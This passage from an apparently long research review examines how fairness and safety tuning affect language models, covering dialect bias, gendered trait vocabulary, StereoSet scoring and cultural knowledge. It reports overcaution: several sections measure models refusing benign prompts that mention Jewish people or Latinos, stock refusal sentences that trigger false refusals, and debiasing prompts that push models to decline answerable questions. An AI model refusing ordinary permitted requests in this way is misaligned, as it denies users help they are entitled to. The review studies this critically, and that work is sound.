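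The result changes with human-written text. On 2,365 pairs of real AAE texts and standard English rewrites, only six of the 17 models preferred the standard version, while nine significantly preferred AAE. The rule-based translations may have scored badly because they read unnaturally. AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of one translation tool at only about 3 out of 5. But Mire and colleagues had to score the human texts without a prompt, and reward models are normally used with one.

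Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found no uniform penalty for AAE. Reward models scored isolated words found only in AAE higher than words found only in standard English, but the penalty for complete answers in AAE depended on the task and the model. The lower scores for AAE that Dhingra cites therefore do not hold for reward models in general.

The performance gap between AAE and standard English that existed before detoxification remains. In Yang's tests, every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on reasoning problems when they were worded in AAE. In base models, a problem in AAE and the same problem in standard English produced less similar training updates than two unrelated texts in standard English. Post-training cannot be the only source of the gap if the gap already appears in base models.

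### Refusals triggered by identity

Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Users of newer systems, including comedians, have also reported blocks on topics involving identity, and several recent audits have measured how often this happens.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) gave benign and harmful prompts to 21 open-weight models and had two of these models classify all the answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused an average of 8.6% of benign prompts on ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier version of Llama refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

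Other models rarely refuse harmless prompts. On a benchmark of harmless openings from Wikipedia, Llama-2-7B refused 8.9%, Llama-3-8B 2.8%, Llama-3.3-70B 0.01%, and two DeepSeek models none. Safety does not seem to require such refusals, because models' rates of refusing benign prompts barely correlated with their rates of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that the differences come from post-training, but they compared finished models, so they can't separate the effect of fairness data from that of other safety data.

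A group's name also affects how models treat requests they should refuse. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 hostile requests from an existing dataset so that only the target group changed. Refusals were most common for Jews, Muslims, Mexicans and transgender people, and least common for groups such as men, Americans and Taoists. The two audits together suggest that naming Jewish people or Latin Americans makes refusal more likely whether or not the request is hostile.

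In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) varied the user's identity but not the subject of the request. They asked two models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests included a profile such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no profile but gave the instruction in AAE or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. The results for the other model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, were as follows.

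| How the request was worded | Sentences not completed | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no profile | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAE instruction, no profile | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish instruction, no profile | 0.8% | 2 |
| White profile | 20.7% | 15 |
| Singaporean profile | 18.8% | 6 |
| Black profile | 28.9% | 7 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity sets off safety filters and that dialect bypasses them, but their figures support a more limited conclusion. AAE instructions failed slightly more often than plain standard English ones, so AAE did not bypass filters that the plain requests had set off. The failure rate rose from 4.5% to 20.7% with the white profile, and by a further 8.2 points with the Black profile. This suggests that most of the increase came from including a profile at all, though the further 8.2 points do depend on race, since the rest of the wording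 was identical.

It is less certain that safety training caused this difference. Of the 1,743 failures, 1,705 were requests for clarification or for the rest of the prompt, and only 38 were explicit refusals. This pattern is weak evidence of a filter that reacts to identity words. The requests still burden users, though, and Black users would have faced them most often. The experiment also tested the service users receive, not whether the model can write in AAE.

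### Prejudice that remains after tuning

A model can lose the ability to use a dialect and still be biased against the people who speak it. Researchers call a bias overt if it appears when a text names someone's race, and covert if it appears when the text only implies race, for example through dialect.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether preference tuning reduces covert bias. They used a method that Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had developed in 2024 from a sociolinguistic test, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. The model receives a tweet in a frame such as 'He says "...". He is', and the researchers record the probability of a trait word t as the next word. They do this for n tweets in AAE and for their standard English versions, then calculate:

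association(t) = (1/n) Σ ln [p(t | AAE tweetᵢ) / p(t | standard versionᵢ)]

A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly to speakers of AAE. An unbiased model would score zero on every trait.

Llama 3 8B linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English (AAE), and neutral ones to standard English. Three forms of preference tuning, including DPO, hardly changed this pattern. Longer training, other preference data and training examples translated into AAE also had little effect. Covert associations were harder to shift than overt ones, and became more resistant if the model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO moved the average trait score by 0.175 without SFT and by 0.053 after it. Meta's own tuned version, Llama 3 Instruct, had a flatter pattern but linked nearly all the traits to standard English.

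The covert bias remained after tuning, as did the gender associations that Bai and colleagues tested. Most of the training used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, so the experiment can't show what either kind of data did alone. Those comparisons weren't designed to reduce dialect prejudice. Barnhart and colleagues used small models and trained only a small set of added weights, so fuller training might have a larger effect.

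### Formulaic refusals

False refusals may depend more on how the example answers in safety data are worded than on what a model learns from the data about social groups. Many of these answers open with a similar sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain why. If that opening follows every risky-looking prompt, a model can learn to produce it in response to single words.

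In *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They varied only the answers to the harmful requests, training some copies on a stock refusal followed by an explanation and others on the explanation alone. The tests included safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

Without the stock sentence, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the safe questions in one benchmark, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one safety test but rose from 2% to 6% on another. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. The repetition seems to matter, because a model trained to begin every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" answered only 44% of the safe questions. Using 15 different refusal sentences raised the share to 55%.

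The ordinary instructions were the same in every condition, so helpfulness data cannot explain the difference. The wording of safety answers clearly causes some false refusals, but not all of them, since the best of these Llama models still failed to answer 29% of the safe questions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) points to another cause, the similarity between a harmless question and the harmful requests used in training. As the researchers reworded harmless questions to be less like those requests, models refused the questions less often.

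In the test closest to the question of identity, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to answers to requests containing one chosen word, which affected about 51 of the 256 examples. With "shoot" as the chosen word, the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for harmless "kill" questions barely changed. The other words were "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal". None of these words names a group of people, so the experiment does not show that "Jewish" or "gay" can become triggers in the same way. The 2021 findings make that plausible, because hostile requests in safety data often name the groups they target, just as toxic comments do. Researchers could test this by attaching the stock refusal only to hostile requests about one group and then asking the model harmless questions about that group.

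## Removing gender stereotypes from sentences about jobs

Debiasing has a smaller target than detoxification, which changed how models handled a whole dialect, so it could in principle leave the rest of a model's range of expression intact. But the link between jobs and gender goes beyond pronouns. Models also tend to describe nurses as caring and engineers as ambitious. Psychologists call words about warmth towards others communal and words about drive and independence agentic. Stereotypes assign communal traits to women and agentic traits to men.

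A developer can weaken this association by removing such words from sentences about jobs, which makes the portrayals less vivid, or by giving every worker both kinds of trait, which should make them fuller. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) compared six methods for giving workers both kinds of trait and measured vocabulary as well as bias.

### Six methods, twenty jobs

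For each of twenty jobs, each model had to complete a sentence with an opening such as "The nurse was" or "The plumber was" in 8 to 15 words. Mahesh listed ten agentic words, including "confident" and "decisive", and ten communal ones, including "caring" and "loyal". A sentence complied if it contained at least one word from each list. The prompt did not mention this requirement, so compliance had to come from the method.

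Two of the methods used the finished assistants GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B. Mahesh kept all their output in one method and only sentences with at least one listed word in the other. Filtering could not produce balanced sentences, because none of the assistants ever used words from both lists in the same sentence.

Constrained decoding controls which words a model chooses as it writes. Mahesh applied a system called Ctrl-G to GPT-2 Large. Ctrl-G expresses a requirement as rules for tracking which words have appeared so far. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that Ctrl-G also builds a simpler statistical copy of the language model and uses it to steer the writing towards sentences that satisfy the rules.

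The other three methods started from the 8-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.1. For SFT, a program filled 18 sentence templates with words from the two lists to make 750 balanced examples. For DPO, Mahesh used 750 pairs of sentences, with the balanced sentence in each pair marked as preferred.

The last method, iterative null-space projection, changes the model's internal representation of text. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers train a simple classifier to tell from these vectors whether a word is masculine or feminine. The classifier's weights point in a direction v, which they scale to length 1 and then remove from every vector h:

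h′ = h − (h · v)v

Other directions may still carry information about gender, so *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the method, trains a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeats the removal until classifiers can no longer detect gender. Mahesh needed 23 to 26 rounds, using 39 word pairs such as "king" and "queen". That many rounds may do unnecessary damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hides gender about as well and disturbs other relationships between words less.

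The results differed widely.

| Method | Model | Sentences with both kinds of word | Sentences with any listed word | Distinct word pairs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | Three assistants | 0% | 13–20% | 0 | 0.79–1.18 |
| Constrained decoding | GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 13 | 1.31 |
| SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.87% | 99.97% | 100 | 3.28 |
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 34% | 24 | 1.85 |
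| Null-space projection | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09% | 5% | 4 | 1.96 |

A word pair is one agentic and one communal word in the same sentence, so 100 pairs are possible. Entropy measures how evenly a model used the ten words on each list, with a maximum of about 3.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of words. The SFT model effectively used 9.8 of the ten agentic words and 9.7 of the ten communal words. Constrained decoding effectively used only 1.4 agentic words, because it called nearly everyone "confident", and 4.4 communal words.

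### What the word counts can show

Mahesh concludes that SFT is the best of these methods because it combines near-perfect compliance with the greatest variety. But the twenty words counted are the ones the templates supplied, so a model that had only learned to fill in the templates would also score 100 pairs. The count does not measure whether the model still describes workers in any other words or sentence patterns.

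The SFT model may have become narrower. The three assistants used none of the listed words in 80 to 87% of their sentences, so those sentences could describe other things, such as a nurse being late for a shift. After SFT, all but 20 of 15,000 sentences described the worker's character with two adjectives from the lists, and the 15-word limit left little space for anything else. The habit therefore also carried over to the five jobs that Mahesh had excluded from the training examples.

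Constrained decoding may have done poorly for other reasons. GPT-2 Large is a much older and smaller model than Llama 3.1. Mahesh also had it search for the most probable sentences that met the rule, whereas the SFT model sampled its words at a temperature of 1. This kind of search will favour stock phrases under almost any rule, as Mahesh acknowledges. The 13 pairs may therefore be due more to the search than to the constraint.

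Mahesh's measure of fluency has a similar problem. It uses GPT-2's perplexity on the finished sentences, where lower means more fluent. Constrained decoding scored 29.5, null-space projection 33.6, SFT 67.8 and DPO 76.8, while GPT-4o scored about 65. GPT-2 will naturally assign low perplexity to the output of its own larger version. Repetitive sentences can also score well, so a model could improve its fluency score by narrowing what it expresses.

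### Did DPO teach avoidance?

Two thirds of the DPO model's sentences contained no listed word. Mahesh takes this as a sign that the model learned to avoid gendered description and produce safe, neutral text instead. If so, this would be a clear case of a fairness intervention removing acceptable content.

The figures give this reading little support. The DPO model used at least one listed word in 34% of its sentences, more than any of the three assistants. The assistants are different models, so the comparison is weak evidence either way, and Mahesh did not test Llama 3.1 8B before training. Elsewhere, Mahesh suggests that DPO taught the model to use single trait words more often without combining them, which fits the figures better.

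The low compliance could also have a simpler explanation, which is that balanced sentences were rare before DPO. DPO makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, starting from the model's existing probabilities. If balanced sentences made up 0.5% of the output at the start, they could become nine times as common and still make up only 4.5%.

One experiment cannot establish Mahesh's broader claim that no method based on pairwise preferences can teach a model to combine two traits. The DPO run used a quarter of the SFT run's learning rate, so the runs differed in more than the training method. Developers usually apply preference tuning after SFT, but Mahesh did not test DPO on a model that had already learned to write balanced sentences.

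### What null-space projection removed

Null-space projection provides better evidence of loss, although its effect was probably smaller than Mahesh suggests. Mahesh writes that the method removed about 95% of trait words, but that figure is the share of sentences containing no listed trait word. In the three assistants, this share was already 80 to 87%. If Llama 3.1 8B began in the same range, projection reduced the share of sentences with a listed trait word from 13–20% to about 5%, a fall of roughly 60 to 75%.

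A fall of that size would still matter, because "caring" and "confident" are acceptable words for any worker, and the stereotype lies in whom they are used to describe. The 39 word pairs that defined the gender directions were words like "father" and "mother", not words from the trait lists. Trait words may have disappeared because the model's representations of them overlap with its representation of gender, so removing gender weakened them too. The figure of four distinct pairs adds no further evidence, since only about 14 of the method's 15,000 sentences contained both kinds of word.

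SFT, DPO and null-space projection all started from the same assistant, so its earlier helpfulness tuning cannot explain the differences between them. The experiment shows that different fairness interventions can leave a model with very different vocabularies. It did not include results for the original assistant, so we cannot tell how much any of them narrowed its vocabulary.

### The same model before and after

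Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, measured that assistant before and after debiasing. They trained it on 100 ordinary instructions and 500 examples that respond to a biased statement in three steps, for instance by identifying the stereotype, imagining a person who contradicts it and describing that person in detail.

They then had both versions complete 50 sentence openings from HONEST, a test for hurtful completions, and asked GPT-5.5 to rate the results. The average harm score fell from 0.96 to 0.76 on a scale of 0 to 6, while respectful specificity barely changed, from 1.66 to 1.60 out of 2. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 96.8% to 99.5%. This training slightly reduced stereotyping with no visible loss of word variety. But counting word sequences is a poor way to detect differences in content, and 50 sentences are too few to show which kinds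 of people or jobs a model has stopped writing about.

Raj and colleagues also put the three-step procedure in the prompt without training the model. The harm score fell much further, to 0.08, but the model mostly stopped completing the sentences. Its rating for refusal or deflection rose from 0.10 to 1.90 out of 2, and specificity fell to 0.50. Distinct four-word sequences fell to 60%, partly because nearly all the outputs repeated the step labels.

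The same prompt had a different effect on openings about work, such as "The woman started working as". Raj and colleagues generated 3,000 continuations with the prompt and 3,000 without it, and used an automatic classifier to label how favourably each one presented the person. With the prompt, neutral continuations fell from about 74% to 23%, while positive ones rose from about 25% to 65% and negative ones from 0.5% to 4.5%. In one pair of examples, the continuation without the prompt described a Black person who had earned money from a social media challenge, and the one with it described an accomplished scientist and successful entrepreneur.

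Praise thus replaced plain description as the default tone. It is unclear whether the range of continuations also narrowed. The share of unique continuations rose from 87% to 99% across the openings about work and a second set about respect, but Raj and colleagues did not count how many different jobs appeared, so the model may still have repeated a few jobs, such as scientist and artist.

### Stereotype scores and coherence scores

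Most debiasing studies do not measure the variety of free text. Many of them use *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a collection of nearly 17,000 test items about gender, professions, race and religion, written by paid crowdworkers in the United States. Each item has three possible completions. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotyped option is "soft", the anti-stereotyped one is "determined" and the unrelated one is "fish". Researchers only compare the probabilities the model assigns to the three options, without having it write any text.

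The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotyped option more probable than the anti-stereotyped one. An unbiased model would score 50. The coherence score, which Nadeem and colleagues call the language modeling score, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one. Its ideal value is 100. A third score combines them:

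combined = coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50

A model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40/50, or 72. If debiasing moves the stereotype score to 55 but lowers coherence to 80, the combined score is still 72. A lower combined score can therefore result from more bias, less coherence or both.

Coherence is also different from range. A model could describe every nurse it writes about as "kind" and still have perfect coherence, because it could still assign a higher probability to "determined" than to "fish".

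Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, pointed out that a model that picks options at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50, so debiasing can appear to work by making a model worse. They tested five techniques on GPT-2 and on BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three models that fill in missing words. SentenceDebias, which subtracts an estimated gender component from the model's representations, improved GPT-2's gender stereotype score the most, lowering it from 62.7 to 56.1. But it also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 30.2 to 65.5.

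Null-space projection raised GPT-2's perplexity by about two fifths, to 42.5, yet the coherence score rose slightly, from 91.0 to 91.6. The coherence score can evidently rise even when a model becomes substantially worse at predicting acceptable text. GPT-2 had no helpfulness tuning, so these losses came from the debiasing. However, they are losses in general predictive ability and do not show which styles or topics became rarer.

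Meade and colleagues also tested counterfactual data augmentation, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers add copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "he" becomes "she", and train the model further. GPT-2's perplexity rose to 35.3, and its gender stereotype score got slightly worse. The damage may depend on how natural the added sentences are. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) used large language models to write richer context for the swapped sentences, and reports less bias and better language modelling.

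### Side effects on other groups

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one kind of bias affects the others. They applied four techniques to ten models with one to seven billion parameters, using each technique to target gender, profession, race and religion in turn. They measured each of the 160 interventions on all four StereoSet categories.

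The combined score for the targeted category improved significantly in 33 interventions (20.6%). In the categories that an intervention did not target, the score fell significantly in about 151 of 480 evaluations (31.5%). These declines are frequent enough to be a serious problem, but they do not support the paper's conclusion that debiasing significantly harmed the models in most runs. Some results also rest on few items, with only 78 for religion and 242 for gender.

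Interventions aimed at profession lowered the combined score for profession itself by 3.2 points on average. Chand and colleagues attribute such effects to overlap between concepts. Models learn about religion, gender and jobs from the same texts, so changing one representation disturbs the others. This overlap may also explain why null-space projection reduced trait words in Mahesh's experiment.

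The techniques also differed in how often they lowered the stereotype score they targeted. Subtracting a bias direction from one layer of the model did so in 35% of runs, and subtracting it from the last five layers did so in 42.5%. An instruction to avoid stereotypes worked in 45% of runs. BiasEdit, which makes small changes to the model's weights, worked in 72.5%, but its results varied most. Seven of the ten models became less coherent on average, and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence.

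None of these techniques resembles the large-scale supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning used to train commercial assistants. Three leave the weights unchanged, and Chand and colleagues applied BiasEdit to a single layer. Their results show that narrow fairness interventions can have broad side effects, but not that fairness data in post-training has the same effects. They also did not measure the range of what models can express.

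### Can a retention term limit the damage?

One reply to findings of this kind is that the training objective can protect what developers want to keep. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, the work that introduced BiasEdit, trained small networks to produce changes to a model's weights, using an objective with two parts:

total loss = debiasing loss + λ × retention loss

The debiasing loss is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The retention loss grows when the edit changes the probability of a meaningless sentence, such as the one with "fish", and λ sets the weight of this loss.

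The retention term helped preserve coherence. When the researchers edited a medium-sized GPT-2 to reduce gender bias, its coherence score fell by 52.4 points without the term and by 8.8 with it. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the losses were 29.3 and 4.8 points.

However, the retention term only partly protected the models' other abilities. In Llama 3 8B, the edit brought the gender stereotype score from 72.3 to 49.2, very close to the ideal of 50, but coherence still fell by 13.4 points. Accuracy on three general tests mostly changed by less than two points, although Llama 3 dropped from 70.0% to 65.2% on a reading comprehension test. Raj and colleagues later applied BiasEdit to two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B, and found that it achieved low bias only with substantially worse reasoning. The edited Llama model always preferred the anti-stereotype on StereoSet, which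 gave it a stereotype score of 0. Nadeem and colleagues define this as just as biased as a score of 100.

Debiasing a model through instructions may harm its fluency less. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), GPT-4 rated the coherence of a model's answers with and without debiasing prompts. With the two most effective prompts, the ratings stayed within half a point of the original on a five-point scale. However, the questions were multiple-choice, which leaves little room for variety in the answers.

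BiasEdit's retention term keeps the probability of nonsense steady and was never meant to preserve a model's range of expression. A model could therefore satisfy it while losing most of its acceptable ways to describe a nurse. To protect that range, a term would have to penalize changes in the probabilities of a broad sample of acceptable sentences about nurses, including ones about their work, families and mistakes. Researchers would then need to test it on text the model writes freely, which Xu and colleagues list as a gap in their own evaluation.

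## Debiasing and accurate knowledge about groups

Some associations between groups and traits are true, or reflect customs that members of a society expect each other to know. Christians are more likely than Muslims to be in a church, and the United States has drafted men but not women. A debiasing method that weakens every association between a group and a trait will weaken these too.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, present a method with this problem built in. They make n copies of a sentence opening that differ only in the group they name, and record the model's probabilities for the next word after each copy, p₁ to pₙ. They then fine-tune the model to reduce this loss:

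loss = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here p̄ is the average of the n distributions, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss reaches zero only when the model predicts the same words for every group. With an opening about where a believer goes to pray, it would penalize "church" for Christians and "mosque" for Muslims just as it penalizes a stereotype. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of Christians and churches, and leave it to future work. They checked for damage with general language tests, and BERT's average score barely changed, from 79.2 to 79.1, but those tests do not target knowledge about groups.

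An example from Lan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate a stereotype from a fact. They gave Llama 2 an opening about a Black man on a Sunday. Before debiasing, the model continued with a white police officer killing him in Philadelphia. After debiasing, it wrote that he had been in a serious accident and was in a coma. They present this as a weaker link between race and violence, but the new version also leaves out police killings, which do happen and which a writer might want to write about. One pair of outputs is not enough to tell whether the model writes about police killings less often in general.

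### Stereotypes and customs in Japanese

*Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) introduces SOBACO, a Japanese benchmark built to measure such losses. It has 66 pairs of question templates, each combining a stereotype with a custom. The two questions in a pair differ in only one sentence. They share a background, the rest of their wording and three possible answers, which are two surnames and an option meaning "cannot be determined".

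In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a man and a woman in a relationship, and the model has to say which is the woman. In the bias version, Suzuki hit Sato. This does not reveal either person's sex, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined" and the stereotyped answer is Sato. In the cultural version, Sato celebrated the festival of Shichi-Go-San at the ages of three and seven. Girls celebrate it at those ages and boys at five, so the correct answer is Sato. Other pairs concern age or rank. For example, if Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters a meeting room, Sato is the more senior.

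Yamamoto and colleagues kept the templates that at least three of four Japanese crowdworkers recognized as a stereotype or a custom. Varying the names, some of the words and the order of the answers produced 11,952 questions. The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of valid answers. A score of 0 is neutral, though a model that guesses at random also gets 0.

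The researchers tested ten models with a plain prompt and four debiasing prompts:

- a warning not to give a biased answer;
- an instruction to give a reason for each option before choosing, with no mention of bias;
- an instruction to pick out the stereotyped option and explain it, followed by the question;
- the question, followed by an instruction to answer again without stereotypes.

The last two prompts reduced bias the most and also lowered accuracy on the cultural questions the most. In the worst case, cultural accuracy fell to 25% of its original value. Across all models and prompts, larger reductions in bias were associated with larger losses of cultural accuracy (rank correlation 0.61). Bias reduction had almost no correlation with loss of accuracy on a separate Japanese test of general common sense (0.03).

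The probabilities from Swallow 70B Instruct, a version of Llama trained further on Japanese, show the same pattern.

| Prompt | Stereotyped answer, bias questions | Correct answer, cultural questions | Correct answer, general commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Warning | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Answer again without stereotypes | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Accuracy fell largely because the models chose "cannot be determined" more often. When told to answer again without stereotypes, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B chose it for 94% of the bias questions, up from 58%, and for 84% of the cultural ones, up from 25%. It is the correct answer to only about 2% of the cultural questions, so the model answered at most about 18% of them correctly, compared with 53% under the plain prompt. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, lost much less accuracy. With the same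 prompt, its share of "cannot be determined" answers to cultural questions rose only from 17% to 23%.

The contrast with general commonsense is weaker evidence than it looks. The commonsense test was much easier for the models, and it has no "cannot be determined" option, so they could not fail on it in the main way they failed on the cultural questions. Two of the three wordings of the plain prompt also included an instruction to rely only on the background provided, but the cultural questions require outside knowledge. The models may have given some of their "cannot be determined" answers because they were following that instruction.

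### Prompts leave the knowledge in place

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model retains its knowledge of Shichi-Go-San and will use it again when the developer removes the instruction. The main SOBACO results therefore show how a debiasing instruction changes a model's answers, but not that fairness training erases cultural knowledge.

Yamamoto and colleagues also ran one training experiment, fine-tuning Swallow 70B Instruct on 7,410 questions about disability, nationality, physical appearance and religion from BBQ, an American bias benchmark. The model's bias score and cultural accuracy both fell on SOBACO, which covers none of these categories. The model was already a tuned assistant, so its earlier helpfulness tuning cannot explain the change.

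The added training may have taught the model a habit of answering that there is not enough information, rather than removing what it knew. That answer is correct for many BBQ questions. The experiment had no comparison model trained on questions of the same form about topics other than social groups.

General instruction tuning had no consistent effect on accuracy on the cultural questions. Under the plain prompt, accuracy rose from 37% to 53% with tuning for Llama 3.1 70B but fell slightly, from 40% to 38%, for the smaller Swallow model.

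### When treating groups differently is correct

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests reward models for ignoring groups. They reviewed 37 benchmarks and judged that 32 treat any difference between groups as bias. Their alternative measures difference awareness, the ability to recognize a difference between groups when it matters, and contextual awareness, the ability to do so only when it matters.

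The multiple-choice questions are either descriptive, with a factual answer, or normative, with an answer that depends on a value. Each kind has four sets of 2,000 questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. The descriptive sets cover religious populations, occupations, American law and claims for asylum. The normative sets cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

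One descriptive question concerns a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The model has to say whether the store might refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct answer is the cap, because American civil rights law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. That rule covers a hijab but not an ordinary cap, so a model that treats all headwear alike gets the law wrong.

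One of Wang and colleagues' normative questions is whether more effort should go into recruiting Black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts. They count "Black Americans" as correct because the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and Black Americans' share of it is less than three quarters of their share of all employment. In the matching question, about ticket agents, the correct answer is "neither" because the pay is low and neither group is especially underrepresented. The researchers state openly that this scoring assumes affirmative action is needed to correct for past discrimination.

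Let A be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and W the number of times the model singles out a group in the 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment. Then:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model with 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.6 on the first measure and 0.75 on the second. A model scores 1 and 0.5 if it makes every correct distinction but also singles out a group every time it should not. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both.

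In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two established fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Among the ten models, those that scored higher on a general knowledge exam had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

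The researchers then gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts from earlier work. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and much further on normative questions than on descriptive ones. On some descriptive questions, the models changed correct answers to wrong ones. For example, a model that had identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would say, once told to be fair, that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because a model told to be fair tends to grant a claim to one group rather than deny it to both.

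One of the four prompts told the model to answer as if it had never seen anyone's race, sex or religion, so a lower score with that prompt partly measures how well the model followed the instruction. The other three only asked for answers that were unbiased, objective or free of stereotypes. Prompts that encouraged the models to recognize differences raised difference awareness on the normative questions, but they also led the models to make more unjustified distinctions.

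As with SOBACO, these losses came from instructions. Wang and colleagues compared five instruction-tuned models with their base models, and each tuned model did better on both measures. Post-training as a whole therefore did not reduce these scores, although the comparison cannot rule out that its fairness data lowered them while other data raised them. The scores are also limited as evidence about expressive range because the test excludes open-ended tasks such as storytelling. Wang and colleagues left these out because a story prompt does not specify whether characters should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

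### The dispute over group-blind models

People who favour group-blind models argue that wrong distinctions cause harm. A model that treats an applicant differently because of religion may keep that person from getting a job, and one that exaggerates a difference between groups can make it seem natural and fixed. Wang and colleagues, who want models to recognize differences, acknowledge both risks. Their results also provide some support for group-blindness, since they found no prompt that made models distinguish between groups only when they should. Equal treatment is also easy to test, because a developer can swap the group in a prompt and check whether the answer changes. The US Supreme Court moved American law in this direction in 2023, when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard.

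Critics of blindness answer that ignoring groups also causes errors. An employer who relies on the wrong answer about the hijab may break the law. A moderator deciding which posts to escalate needs to know that calling a Muslim a terrorist repeats a stereotype, while calling an atheist one does not. In medicine, Wang and colleagues cite work by Anna Zink and others in which algorithms that took race into account could correct for racial disparities better than those that ignored it. Critics also argue that if a model ignores past discrimination, present gaps between groups are easier to mistake for innate differences. Google's racially diverse images of Nazis are the best-known case of a system getting history wrong in this way.

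Much of this disagreement disappears once the task is specified. A model should usually ignore religion when ranking job applicants, but the same model may also have to explain to an employer when religion matters under employment law. On descriptive questions, a group-blind answer is an error, and a debiasing method that produces more such answers has removed acceptable output. If the model's facts are unreliable, it should express uncertainty rather than assert that the groups are the same.

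Normative questions are different because people disagree about which answers are correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action will think a model has improved when it stops recommending extra recruitment of Black analysts. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting users choose which question sets to apply. A lower score on the normative questions shows that the model's default opinion has changed, but the benchmark does not test whether the model can still argue for its previous opinion.

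### Methods meant to keep this knowledge

In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) propose KnowBias, a method that strengthens what a model knows about bias instead of suppressing its associations. They ask the model 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, and calculate how much each neuron contributes to the expected answer. Whenever the model runs, they multiply the activity of the neurons that contribute most by a fixed factor (2 in the Llama models and 3.5 in Qwen). The method amplifies at most 0.21% of the neurons and requires no retraining.

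Pan and colleagues report that KnowBias largely preserves general ability. They tested three models on four reasoning tests. Some of the twelve scores rose, but four fell by between 4.9% and 5% of their original value, just under the 5% drop that they count as a decline.

They also tested difference awareness, but only with the set on harmful assumptions and one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. KnowBias raised the model's difference awareness from 0.24 to 0.33, which is only the level of random guessing, and its contextual awareness from 0.23 to 0.47. The gain in contextual awareness is clearer, but this set tests whether a model can recognize a stereotype, which is the knowledge that KnowBias amplifies. BiasEdit, the weight-editing method, lowered difference awareness slightly, to between 0.20 and 0.22.

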